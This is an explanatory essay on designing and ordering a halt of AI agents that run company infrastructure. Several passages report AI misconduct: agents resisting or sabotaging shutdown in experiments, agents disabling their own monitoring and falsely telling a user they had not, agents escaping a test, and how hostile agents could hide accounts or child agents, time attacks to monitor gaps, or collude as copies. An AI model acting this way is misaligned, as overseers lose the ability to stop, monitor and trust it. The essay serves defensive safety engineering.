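| Revoke credentials | 0, with some coasting | Changes made with known credentials | Unexpired tokens, hidden accounts |
| Read-only pause | 2 | Further changes | Agents that can still read secrets |

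None of these repairs the mismatched keys or cancels the midnight job. So far the example supports the sceptic.

### How strict the requirement should be

IEC 61511 lets a plant pass through intermediate safe states, so it doesn't have to be free of all risk as soon as it stops. Halting an agent can likewise be acceptable if people can then bring the infrastructure to an acceptable condition before serious harm occurs. In the example, they have ten hours to cancel the midnight job, but the mismatched keys are already making services reject one another's messages. An outage is tolerable in a system that books meeting rooms but may not be in one that hospitals rely on.

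There must still be some tolerable route to a safe state whenever the stop comes, though this is a weaker requirement. As Chernobyl showed, a stop that works in most conditions can be disastrous in others.

Agents and infrastructure have separate safe states, just as a valve and the plant it protects do. Another flaw in the sceptic's argument is that it treats the two states as one. An agent is in its safe state when it can no longer act. The infrastructure is in its safe state when the services accept one another's messages, each customer has one account and outsiders cannot forge anything. Killing the agents achieves only the agents' safe state. The company has to define the infrastructure's safe state before it can tell which way of stopping the agents is best.

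### Work that can stop at any point

The agents in the example leave half-finished changes when stopped because nobody designed their work to be interrupted. Software engineers have several ways to design work for interruption.

A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If an agent copies a batch of customer accounts and deletes the originals in one transaction, but stops halfway through, the database undoes the copy so that no customer has two accounts.

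Engineers can also make each step safe to repeat. An agent can repeat "install key version 2 on service 261" without changing the result, but repeating "move service 261 to the next key version" would advance the key again. After a halt, people may not know whether the last command was carried out. As *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out, an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. If the step is safe to repeat, people can run it again without first finding out whether it worked.

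A checkpoint is a saved record from which work can resume or to which it can return. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that use checkpoints for agents. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs those actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS divides its work into limited transactions and gives an "Undo Agent" a list of the actions to reverse. But the Undo Agent is itself an AI agent, so a company that halted all its agents would need ordinary software or people to reverse the actions.

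Short-lived credentials limit how long a forgotten agent can act, because they expire after a few minutes unless something renews them. They are the closest of these methods to de-energise-to-trip, provided the agent cannot renew them itself.

### Crash-only software

Candea and Fox (2003) proposed building whole Internet services this way in *Crash-Only Software*. Crash-only software stops only by crashing and starts only by recovering from a crash. Each component's off switch is outside the component and uses none of its code, so the switch works even when that code is faulty. Turning off the virtual machine a program runs on is an example.

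Components keep all important data in separate stores that can survive a crash. They wait only a limited time for each other's replies and hold resources on leases that expire. A watchdog program terminates any computation that cannot renew its lease.

Because the software recovers every time it starts, its recovery code is used regularly instead of sitting unused for years until an accident. Recovery can also be fast. In an informal comparison, Red Hat Linux took 75 seconds to restart after a crash and 104 seconds to shut down and restart cleanly. Candea and Fox argue that when recovery is this fast, it is acceptable to crash a component just because it looks suspicious.

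In the example, the agents could replace the key in three rounds. They would first configure all 400 services to accept both keys, then switch them one by one to signing with the new key, and finally remove the old one. A central record would show which services were done, and the job that destroys the old key would run only if all 400 had confirmed the change.

If somebody kills the agents during the second round, with 260 services switched, every service can still communicate with every other, so a half-finished change is not always unsafe. However, all 400 services now accept the leaked key, whereas only 140 did under the hurried method. The new design handles an interruption better but leaves the company more exposed to a thief until somebody finishes the change. To call this state safe, the company therefore has to name the hazard it is safe against and set a deadline for finishing the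 change.

Crash-only design has limits that matter for agents. Candea and Fox proposed it only for services in a single data centre under one owner, handling many short tasks, most of which are safe to repeat. An agent's task may last for days and involve several companies' systems. Candea and Fox also excluded faults in which a component keeps running but behaves arbitrarily or sends false information, unless other methods turn such a fault into a clean stop.

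Transactions protect against incomplete changes but not against harmful changes that are complete, which a hostile agent may make. If an agent installs a new key correctly on every service and keeps a copy for itself, rolling back unfinished work will not reveal the copy.

It is also unclear how widely companies use these methods for agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of 435 works provided any way to roll back changes. This figure reflects research topics more than company practice, since ordinary databases and deployment tools often have their own rollback functions.

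### Effects that have already reached outsiders

The company cannot unsend the emails to the 30 customers. *Cordon* (2026), a proposed transaction system for agents, separates local changes, which it can undo, from externally visible effects, which somebody must delay, audit or compensate for. Perez lists orders, payments and changed records as other effects that a halt does not undo.

The company can reduce the problem by holding outgoing messages in a queue. If each email waits for half an hour, a halt at 14:00 can discard every email the agents wrote after 13:30. The delay also holds up useful messages, so it suits bulk announcements better than urgent replies to customers.

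The company can send a correction to customers it has already emailed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* describes such compensation as a separate operation that can fail and may not reverse every consequence. Some customers will have discarded the old public key as soon as they read the first email, and now reject messages from the 140 services that still use the old key.

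Reversing changes inside the company is also difficult when many agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. If one agent updated a service's key and another then changed a setting that depends on the new key, restoring the old one may break the service.

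*Always-On Agents* warns that an agent restarted from a checkpoint may repeat actions it has already taken, or regain authority it has already used up. For example, an agent restored to its state at 13:00 might email the customers again, or reuse a manager's one-time approval. People therefore need to keep a record of the agent's outside effects separately from its memory.

### The order of a controlled halt

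If there is time, the company can stop the agents in an order that leaves less to repair:

1. **Accept no new tasks.** Otherwise the amount of work to stop keeps growing. Candea and Fox's prototype held back new requests in a similar way while components restarted.
2. **Freeze deployment.** Code that agents have already submitted could otherwise go into service after they have stopped. Updates that have begun may finish, and a few named people need an exception so that they can make repairs.
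3. **Revoke write access.** The agents first get a short, fixed time to finish their current step. If they could still write during the next stage, they could start new child agents while people were counting the old ones.
4. **List child agents and scheduled jobs.** Staff compare the agents' own account with the records of the cloud provider, the identity system and the job scheduler. In the example they find the midnight job and cancel it.
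5. **Terminate the agents.** Doing this earlier might have destroyed the only record of what they had started.

This is a category 1 stop, a controlled stop that ends with the power off. The deadline for ending write access should depend on when the work will next be consistent. The database migration will be consistent at the end of the current batch, perhaps seconds away, but the hurried key replacement won't be until the whole job is finished. If each service takes ten seconds, the remaining 140 will take about 23 minutes. Stopping after the current service would leave the company with almost the same outage as killing the agents at 14:00.

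If the agents are only expensive or no longer needed, the company should let them finish, as it would a chemical reaction that is dangerous to interrupt. The three-round method leaves the work consistent after every service, so the deadline for finishing can be short.

After termination, the agents should stay off until a person authorizes a restart, just as a tripped plant stays shut down until it is reset. The company also needs people who can complete the key replacement themselves.

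### When the agents may be hostile

The controlled order gives agents time and warning. An agent that receives no new tasks may infer that a halt is coming. If it is trying to keep running, it could use its last minutes of write access to create a hidden account, or it could leave a child agent off its list. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, but the scenarios were artificial and don't show how common this is in practice.

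A company can decide by comparing costs. Suppose that killing the agents at once would cause $200,000 more disruption than a ten-minute controlled halt, and that hostile agents could do $20 million of damage in those ten minutes. Killing them at once is cheaper if the chance that they will do so is above

$200,000 / $20,000,000 = 1%

If crash-only design cuts the cost of the extra disruption to $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.05%. People can then stop an agent abruptly on much weaker evidence, which matters because evidence about an agent's intentions is usually poor.

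Evidence that agents are already using access nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents were on July 19, should normally rule out the controlled order. Evidence that agents have interfered with the monitoring should too, because staff can then no longer tell whether each stage of the halt has worked.

In such cases, staff should first cut off the agents' access and computing, then use records the agents could not alter to list child agents and scheduled jobs. Suspending the agents' virtual machines from outside is better than deleting them, because it stops the programs at once and keeps their memory for investigators. Staff should also pause the job scheduler, because a hostile agent could have set up a job that does damage if the agent stops checking in.

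### What two legal texts leave undefined

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings them "to a halt in a safe state". Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system reaches one, and that it gives no public authority the power to order a running system into one.

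In the example, the company could claim to satisfy the clause by killing the agents, revoking their credentials or pausing them, because the text doesn't specify whether the agents or the infrastructure must be safe. None of the forty AI-governance instruments that Perez surveyed specifies the order of steps in a stop. A Chinese measure on human-like AI services comes closest to specifying what to preserve. It requires providers to store the relevant records when they stop a service over a major security threat.

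The clause doesn't yet apply. Its new starting dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The clause may never cover most agents that work on developer infrastructure. A system can count as high-risk by being a safety component, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes from safety components any system intended solely for purposes such as automation or service efficiency. Agents that replace signing keys would probably be excluded.

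U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to stop an AI system, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The bill had not become law by early October. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and "shut down" the technology.

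The bill doesn't define shutting down. Since it lists this separately from stopping inference, the term presumably means something more, but the bill doesn't mention credentials, child agents, scheduled jobs or half-finished work. If the department ordered the company in the example only to stop inference, the company could truthfully confirm compliance while the midnight job was still waiting to run.

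After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the data the system records about its own operation). This is useful, but the record of which services have the new key might be in a task queue that nobody classifies as telemetry. The bill mentions moving dependent work to a backup system only as something for the department to consider when it writes the rules. The department would also have to publish, within 180 days, voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, which could fill some of the gaps.

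The emergency power would apply only to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which began in a structured test. Lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion still applies once agents have escaped from a test. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties, so it might not apply to an unreleased model that its developer uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of OpenAI's problems in July.

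## Whether a halt can be made independent of the agents it stops

To halt its agents, a company needs working tools for freezing deployment, revoking access and ending processes. Agents may have written those tools, and may maintain the systems the tools run on. The argument for separating control and shutdown systems then takes this form:

1. Misbehaving agents are one of the main reasons for needing a halt.
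2. Agents that maintain developer infrastructure can change some of the parts a halt would use.
3. The same misbehaviour can therefore create the danger and disable the stop, just as a stuck gauge defeats both the controller and the trip that read it.
4. A company should therefore keep enough parts out of its agents' reach to complete a halt without the rest.

The first premise doesn't apply to every halt. When the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, there was no sign that the models obstructed it. If agents had maintained part of the shutdown mechanism, that would have mattered only if the part happened to be broken.

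A halt does not have to be completely separate from the agents it stops. One possible test, modelled on General Design Criterion 24, is to list everything the agents can alter and check whether people could still stop every agent without using any of it. A company fails the test if any step needed for the halt, such as finding out which machines the agents are on, depends on a record that agents can edit.

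### The stop tool and the code beneath it

A stop tool can be a short program that people write themselves and rarely change. But it has to send its commands to another system, usually the scheduler, which decides what runs on which machine. If agents maintain the scheduler, a mistake in their code could make the tool report success while some processes keep running.

Agents may or may not write such code. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* contrasts two possibilities. In the better one, agents use the computing cluster as researchers do, submitting jobs to a scheduler that limits what each job can touch. In the worse one, they also rewrite the scheduler, the routers and the operating system.

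A company might drift towards the second for several reasons. New networking equipment needs new code, and faster infrastructure code saves computing power. A company that suspects hidden flaws in off-the-shelf software might even have agents replace it hurriedly for security. Agents may also work more efficiently when they share machines, which weakens the barriers between them. Redwood Research considers even the better possibility dangerous, because an agent with only a researcher's permissions might still start an unauthorized copy of a model or corrupt training data. But in that case, the scheduler would at least be outside the agents' control.

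### The identity system

Revoking credentials works only if the identity system correctly records who holds them. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained access tokens, including some for the company's cloud identity service and for the platform that builds and tests code in the research environment. Because the agents also had a signing key, deleting their accounts would have done little until somebody replaced the key.

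Shared credentials are a problem even when none are stolen. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package store, so nobody could revoke it for only one group of agents. If each agent has its own credential, and the keys that issue credentials are on a separate system that only people can use, people can halt selected agents and the agents cannot undo the halt.

### The network: Facebook's outage of October 2021

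On October 4, 2021, Facebook disconnected its own data centres during routine maintenance. Facebook (2021) explains in *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* that a command meant to assess capacity on the backbone, the private network linking the data centres, took down every connection in it. Facebook had an audit tool to block such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

A protective feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, stop advertising their location to the internet when they cannot reach the data centres, because this normally indicates a bad connection. When the backbone went down, they all stopped advertising at once, so nobody outside could find them even though they still worked. Like the valve logic at Fukushima's Unit 1, the feature suited the fault its designers had in mind but not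 a much larger one.

The engineers' repair tools depended on the same network. The engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal connection or the separate emergency ("out-of-band") connection, and the loss of the name servers broke many of the tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. The company did not explain why the emergency connection failed along with the main one. When the magazine Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesperson said the company had nothing to add.

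Nobody was attacking Facebook, and its engineers knew the network well. They regularly rehearsed failures by taking a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, which helped them restore services gradually without overloading the electrical systems. But they had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone. So parts that everyone believes are separate can share a dependency that shows up only when it fails.

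A network failure can block a halt command, but it also cuts agents off from much of what they could harm. The failure is more dangerous if the network still works for the agents but not for the people trying to stop them. This could happen with agents inside a data centre if the building lost its outside connections while its internal network kept running.

### The monitoring

Monitoring is meant to show people when to order a halt, but it can also interfere with one. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes an outage on December 11, 2024, that began when the company deployed a service to collect data about its computing clusters. The service overloaded the control plane, the software that administers a cluster, by making thousands of machines send it resource-intensive requests.

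This failure, too, involved no adversary. A test on a smaller cluster had shown no problem. Engineers identified the cause within about four minutes of the deployment, but to fix it they had to remove the new service, which required access to the overloaded control plane. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes later, and the last after more than four hours. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no way to guarantee engineers access to an overloaded control plane, and promised to build one.

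OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, warns that the monitor runs alongside the agent and may detect an action only after it is complete. Such a monitor can trigger a halt, but it cannot replace barriers that prevent the action.

### The people who read agents' summaries

A halt still depends on agents if the people who order it rely on agents to learn what is happening. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, an engineer has half an hour to decide whether an alarm is false, and so has a strong reason to ask an agent to summarize thousands of log entries. If the summary wrongly suggests that the alarm is false, the engineer may not order the halt, even if every other part of the shutdown system works.

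In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two incidents during routine coding tasks, and that one agent then falsely told its user it had not (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

A false report of this kind, like the misleading valve lamp at Three Mile Island, calls for a direct measurement. People need a few readings that reach them without passing through an agent, such as the number of running processes and the power drawn by each rack of machines.

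### Random faults and deliberate ones

A probability of failure on demand describes accidental faults, such as a worn relay. The calculation no longer works if agents act against the halt, as the Triton attackers did when they targeted a plant's safety controllers.

Suppose a stop tool is out of order about 1% of the time, or three and a half days a year. If the need to stop an agent arises at random, the tool will fail about one time in a hundred. But if the agent can tell when the tool is down, and can wait until then to do what the tool would have stopped, the tool will fail every time it is needed.

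Average detection rates have the same weakness. In the test that Axios reported, Anthropic's monitor missed the same 20 attacks every time. An agent that knew which 20 could have used any of them undetected, however well the monitor did on the others.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of several layers can be even more misleading. Suppose a company has two ways to stop its agents, and there is a 5% chance that the agents are skilled enough to defeat the first. If the second is of a similar kind, the same skill will probably defeat it too, so the chance of losing both is close to 5%, not the 0.25% that multiplying would give.

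Researchers dispute how often agents would resist a halt. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents acted to avoid their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4% of test episodes, with large differences between models. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates of non-compliance with requests to stop, from 0.8% to 3.6% depending on the setting, though no model complied every time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve models in an earlier, well-known experiment could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

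Even the low rates are too high for a halt that relies on the agents' cooperation. If a company asked 1,000 agents to stop and 1% carried on, about ten would still be running. None of these rates can serve as a probability of failure on demand, because each depends heavily on the situations the researchers chose.

Several design principles still hold against an adversary. If a shutdown system shares few parts with the agents it stops, they can reach and tamper with less of it. Simple triggers are also harder to fool. For example, a rule that ends every agent's permission at midnight unless a person renews it does not have to recognize misconduct, so an agent cannot get past it by making an attack look like normal work.

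Diversity among the stops helps if defeating each one takes a different ability. For example, a forged credential is useless against an open circuit breaker. Defaulting to a stop may help most, because if agents can run only while they receive fresh permission, destroying the stop system halts them. To keep running, they would have to forge the permission, which is much harder if the signing key is on a machine they cannot reach.

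The figures for failure rates, test intervals and shared failures don't carry over from plants to AI agents, and neither do the safety integrity levels calculated from them. A company therefore can't justify a claim that its halt meets level 2 against hostile agents, but it can report who has tried to defeat the halt, for how long and with what access. Axios reports, for instance, that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched. If such a test found no vulnerabilities, that would show only that those attackers had failed.

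### Monitors built on the same model

Many companies have a second employee review important work. In *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris explains why this may fail when the workers are copies of one model. It is very unlikely that 90% of a large company's employees are spies, but if one copy of a model is secretly working against its developer, the others may well be too.

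If 1% of a company's employees are spies, the chance that both the person who writes a change and a randomly chosen reviewer are spies is about one in ten thousand. If there is a 1% chance that a model is hostile, and copies of it do both jobs, the chance that both are hostile is 1%, a hundred times higher. Adding more copies as reviewers doesn't reduce it. This is the same common-cause problem that leads analysts to assume identical programs will always fail together. The problem also applies to honest mistakes, because a copy may overlook the same flaw the first one did.

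A company could use an older, weaker model that it has more reason to trust as the monitor, though that model may not understand what a stronger agent is doing. A model from another developer would differ more from the agent, but companies train their models on similar material, so the two probably share some blind spots.

The detectors OpenAI introduced after July read a model's internal activity instead of relying on a second model to assess its text. This difference could become more important, because monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less effective even as the agents' behaviour improves. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's evaluations indicate that Astra is more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions, but its written reasoning is harder to monitor.

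The most independent monitors use no model. A fixed rule could raise an alarm whenever an agent creates an administrator account, since agents should never need to. OpenAI is adding decoys, which work on a similar principle because an agent has no legitimate reason to touch them. Such rules miss anything their designers didn't think of, so they supplement other monitors.

OpenAI also recommends having AI agents continually attack a company's own security controls, because ordinary changes open gaps by accident. This should work well for accidental gaps but is less reliable against hostile agents. As with peer review among copies, a tester built on the same model as the hostile agents might find a gap and not report it.

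### Shlegeris's objection to the nuclear analogy

Shlegeris also questions whether safety engineering is the right model for AI. He credits the field with the most methodical way of arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail, which is why AI safety researchers often turn to it. But he thinks it is less relevant than they assume, for two reasons. Accidents in plants usually come from unexpected interactions among many parts that people designed, whereas an AI model has little structure that people designed or understand. Safety engineering also mostly deals with problems that have no adversary.

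He thinks the closest analogy is protection against insiders, such as bank staff who could steal from accounts. Banks and software companies have to give people access to do their work, but they limit what people can do with it. One method is to give engineers a narrow set of permitted commands for repairs. In rare emergencies, engineers can "break the glass" and go beyond these commands, but a second person must approve this or a team reviews it afterwards. AI companies could restrict their agents' access in the same way. They can also watch agents much more closely than employees, and retrain them.

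His second reason is a strong argument against borrowing the industry's failure figures. His first reason applies better to the agents than to the halt, because a circuit breaker, a signing key and a network switch are parts that people designed and can understand one at a time, even if the same isn't true of the model they stop. Companies can therefore use plant engineering for the halt and protections against insiders for the agents' daily work.

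Nuclear plants have adversaries too, but different specialists deal with them. Shlegeris describes NRC inspections in which a mock force attacks the plant and tries to reach equipment whose loss would damage the core. He doubts that physical security offers a general method AI developers could adopt. The exercises do suggest a division of labour in which engineers calculate how often equipment fails by chance and other people try to break it on purpose.

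### Where the stop could be

Axios points out that AI has "no single plug to pull", because powerful systems run across many computers. A company therefore has to choose where to put a stop, and probably needs more than one.

| Place | What has to work | What it stops | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | The agent's training | Agents with that training | At once, if the training worked |
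| Credentials and network | Identity records and network equipment | Anything from one agent to the whole company | Seconds, or until tokens expire |
| Chips | Circuits on the chip and the licensing authority | All work on the chip | When the current licence runs out, perhaps after days |
| Power supply | A switch or timer | Everything on the circuit | At once by hand, or when the timer runs out |

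The most unusual proposal, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026), puts the stop inside the agent by making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. It responds to the worry that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to avoid being turned off, because it could not finish its task afterwards.

The AI would work inside a deliberately weak sandbox, nested in another that is as strong as possible. Between the two would be a button that shuts the AI down. The AI's first goal would be to press that button, and it would do its assigned work only if it could not get out of the inner sandbox. An AI with dangerous abilities would get out and shut itself down, much as excess pressure opens a relief valve.

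Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety:

- Every dangerous level of ability has a lower level below it that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers try an AI between those two levels before they build a more powerful one.
- That AI really does escape and press the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger AI.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds an AI with dangerous abilities, because an earlier one would have shut itself down and ended the work. He calls the assumptions strong. Abilities might jump past the intermediate level, and people might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. An AI might also cause harm on its way to the button, for example by starting other AIs to make sure it stays off.

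A more basic problem with the valve as an independent stop is that it works only if training gave the AI the intended goal. Training that failed to do so is one of the most likely causes of danger, and the same failure would keep the valve from working. Unlike the other stops, the valve is more likely to open the more capable the AI is. Conitzer proposes it as one tool among several, and it would make more sense as an extra layer of protection than as the only one.

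Stops that block credentials or network access are the most practical for everyday use because they can be selective. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account by blocking credentials. These are also the stops that agents are most likely to help maintain. OpenAI now plans two layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and another around the cluster, so that a failure in one should not open the other. Independence is greater if agents can change neither layer and different people maintain each.

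A stop in the chips would be further from the agents' work. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip, every one of which controls some minor but essential operation, such as routing data. The process works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero and blocks its operation.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an outside authority.
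3. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into the circuit, and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the operation stops.

This is de-energise-to-trip with a licence that is hard to forge. Copying an old licence doesn't work because the random number is new each time. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas attackers normally need to find only one weakness. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a current high-end chip. He also recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography, so that one flaw cannot defeat them all.

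The blocks are mixed in among the circuits they control, but independence here depends on whether the agents can alter the stop, and software running on the chip cannot rewrite its wiring. The close mixing also makes physical tampering harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies a drawback of on-chip checks in general. When the same chip runs the work and checks it, better security may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, so the paper suggests separate hardware for checking.

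Petrie designed the blocks mainly against people who steal or divert chips, and they are better suited to that than to an urgent halt. A licence might last for days so that a network fault doesn't stop legitimate work, but agents could then keep running until it expired, even after someone decided to stop them. Shorter licences would stop agents sooner but make the chips more dependent on the network. New chips also take years to design, and replacing the old ones takes even longer.

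The simplest way to stop agents is to cut their power. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* proposes a mechanical timer that cuts the power to a group of processors unless a person resets it. The timer uses no software, so agents cannot reprogram it. But it works only on machines that have the switch, and a commenter on the proposal objects that a hostile AI could copy itself elsewhere first. The timer would also cut off harmless work on the same circuit. If a person has to reset it every week and nothing is ever wrong, they may start resetting it out of habit, without checking anything.

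The more selective a stop is, the more parts it tends to share with the agents. A company can therefore arrange its stops in layers, as a chemical plant does, first revoking the agents' credentials and cutting the power only if the earlier measures fail.

### A stop is also a target

An independent stop can be used to shut down a company. Thieves or extortionists might want control of it, and an insider might use it out of spite. Petrie considers three attacks on his design. Someone who stole the authority's key could issue unlimited licences, someone who destroyed every copy of it could disable the chips permanently, and someone who cut the network could keep new licences from arriving. His remedies include keeping backup keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, requiring several parties to approve a licence, and providing another way to deliver licences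 if the network fails.

An agent can also obey a request to stop from someone who has no authority to make it. Biyani and colleagues found that, without a way to check where a request came from, some of the models that most reliably obeyed authorized requests to stop also obeyed many unauthorized ones. This is another reason to put the main stop outside the agent, where people can control who uses it.

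The best reply to the objection is that an attacker does less harm by triggering a needless halt, which causes an outage, than by disabling the stop, which may leave nobody able to end a dangerous run. A company can therefore let any one of several people stop the agents but require at least two to restart them. Requiring several approvals for each new licence has a similar effect, because a missing approval leads to a stop. But requiring several approvals to order a halt would let one absent or compromised person keep the agents running.

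Facebook's outage shows that protection against misuse can also slow down repairs. The company still thought the security of its buildings was worth the delay, because intrusions are a daily concern and such outages are rare. That trade-off is harder to accept for a halt, since people need to keep intruders away from the stop and also reach it within minutes. A stop button in a guarded, always-staffed control room would meet both needs better than one in a locked building across the country.

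The reply holds only if a needless halt is tolerable. If a company cannot run its services or repair its systems without agents, an attacker who can trigger the stop can do the company serious harm, and the people responsible for the stop have a reason to make it harder to use.

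## Who does the agents' work after a halt

After a halt, somebody has to deal with the agents' half-finished tasks, and new work keeps arriving. A stopped reactor still needs cooling because of its decay heat. The closest equivalent for agents is the upkeep that computer systems need for as long as they run.

### Tasks that cannot wait

The times below are rough illustrations for a large company, not measurements. Each depends on how much slack the company has left itself.

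| Task | If nobody does it | Rough time to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping customer services up | A crashed service stays down | Minutes to hours |
| Restarting long training runs | Expensive processors stand idle after a crash | Hours |
| Clearing full disks | Databases stop accepting data | Hours if a fault is flooding the logs, otherwise days or weeks |
| Patching security flaws | Attackers get in through a known flaw | Hours to weeks |
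| Renewing certificates | Programs refuse to connect to one another | Less than a day to several months |
| Replacing failed machines | Spare capacity runs out | Weeks to months |

A computer proves its identity to another with a certificate, a file that expires on a fixed date. If agents renew a 90-day certificate a month before it expires, people have at least a month to take over after a halt. If the certificate lasts only 24 hours, they have less than a day. People usually have more time to take over handling hardware failures. In a company with 10,000 machines that each fail about once in five years, five or six fail every day, so 500 spares last about three months.

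Some of this work doesn't need agents. Ordinary programs have renewed certificates and restarted crashed services for years, and they can keep running during a halt. A company can therefore reduce the work people must cover during a halt by already having simple programs that people understand handle routine tasks with deadlines.

A halt can also give people work they never had before. The publication Every reports that James Katz, an infrastructure engineer at OpenAI, and his team built a tool that lets colleagues export data through an agent without knowing SQL, the language normally used to query databases. Within a couple of weeks, the tool accounted for more than half of the export system's use. If the agents stopped, those colleagues would have to wait or ask Katz's team, which already has more work than it can handle.

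### A backlog that grows by 40 a day

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100 interventions a day, such as repairing a failed job or freeing space on a disk, and each would take a person two hours. After a halt, 15 people working eight hours a day take over:

work arriving: 100 × 2 = 200 hours a day

work done: 15 × 8 = 120 hours a day, or 60 interventions

backlog: 100 − 60 = 40 more interventions each day

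The backlog reaches 120 after three days and 280 after a week. The company would need 25 people to keep up. The model assumes that problems arrive at a steady rate and don't get worse while they wait, and that 15 people are at work every day, which takes 21 employees if each works five days a week.

The two-hour figure is a guess. Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running gives an average of six hours per incident, according to *25% on-call rule, paging, actionable alerts* (umeshsingla, 2019). At that rate, 15 people would complete 20 interventions a day and the backlog would grow by 80 a day. But the six hours include writing a report and fixing the underlying bugs, which can often wait, and many interventions are simpler than an incident. Others could take far longer. Anthropic estimated that the training crashes Claude diagnosed in about two hours would have taken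 a person two or three days.

The order in which people do the work matters as much as the amount. If 30 of the 100 daily interventions are urgent and the other 70 can each wait a week, the 15 people can do all the urgent ones and 30 of the others each day. If they always take the oldest postponed job first, they will meet every deadline for about 12 days. After that they will miss deadlines every day unless more people join or the agents return.

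Neglected problems can also cause new ones, for example when a full disk crashes a database. If the backlog produces new interventions equal to 5% of its size each day, it reaches about 2,660 after 30 days instead of 1,200.

Decay heat is easier to plan for than the backlog of agents' work because it falls along a known curve, whatever the crew does. The backlog may grow or shrink, depending on how many people there are to do the work, how skilled they are and what condition the software is in. A company can estimate it only from its own records and by trying to work without agents.

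### When a halt reduces the work

The model also assumes that the same problems would arise whether or not agents were running. But many faults come from software changes, and halted agents no longer make any.

Suppose that agents' changes cause 60 of the 100 daily interventions. These don't end as soon as the agents halt, because a bad change may take days to cause trouble. If they halve every two days, the backlog peaks at about 50 after three days, and the 15 people clear it by about day eight. In this case the residual work fades by itself, much as decay heat does. In the long run, the 15 people can keep up if agents' changes caused at least 40 of the original 100 interventions.

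Facebook's records suggest that changes cause a large share of faults. acmqueue's *Fail at Scale* reports that incidents in which Facebook missed its internal reliability goals were much rarer at weekends, although traffic stayed the same. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without incidents were Christmas week and the week when employees were writing peer reviews.

OpenAI's recent experience is consistent with this. Emma Tang's data infrastructure team received five to ten times as many proposed code changes as a year earlier. The team told Every that reliability problems, such as late data and broken dashboards, had also increased.

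However, Facebook's automatic maintenance presumably carried on over Christmas, whereas a halt stops the agents' repairs as well as their changes. Hardware keeps failing, and attackers keep looking for flaws. A long freeze also becomes risky because it holds up security patches, which are changes too. A company could find out whether its backlog would grow or shrink during a halt by recording whether a recent change by an agent caused each intervention.

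### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had to manage without an important piece of automation for several days in October 2025. The automation was ordinary software, not AI, and maintained the records that translate the name of DynamoDB, a widely used database service, into network addresses.

Three copies of the program did the same work in separate locations so that the work could continue if one failed. On the night of October 19, one copy fell behind and installed an old plan, and another deleted that plan as out of date. This left DynamoDB's main Virginia service with no address, and none of the copies could repair its address records, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The service became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the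 records by hand at 2:25.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later described what had slowed the engineers down, according to a transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Many of the repair tools relied on the program that had failed, so the engineers had to fix some of the tools first. Hundreds of alarms went off, and the one that pointed straight to the cause got lost among them. The records were also named with long random identifiers, which suited machines but were hard for tired people to read.

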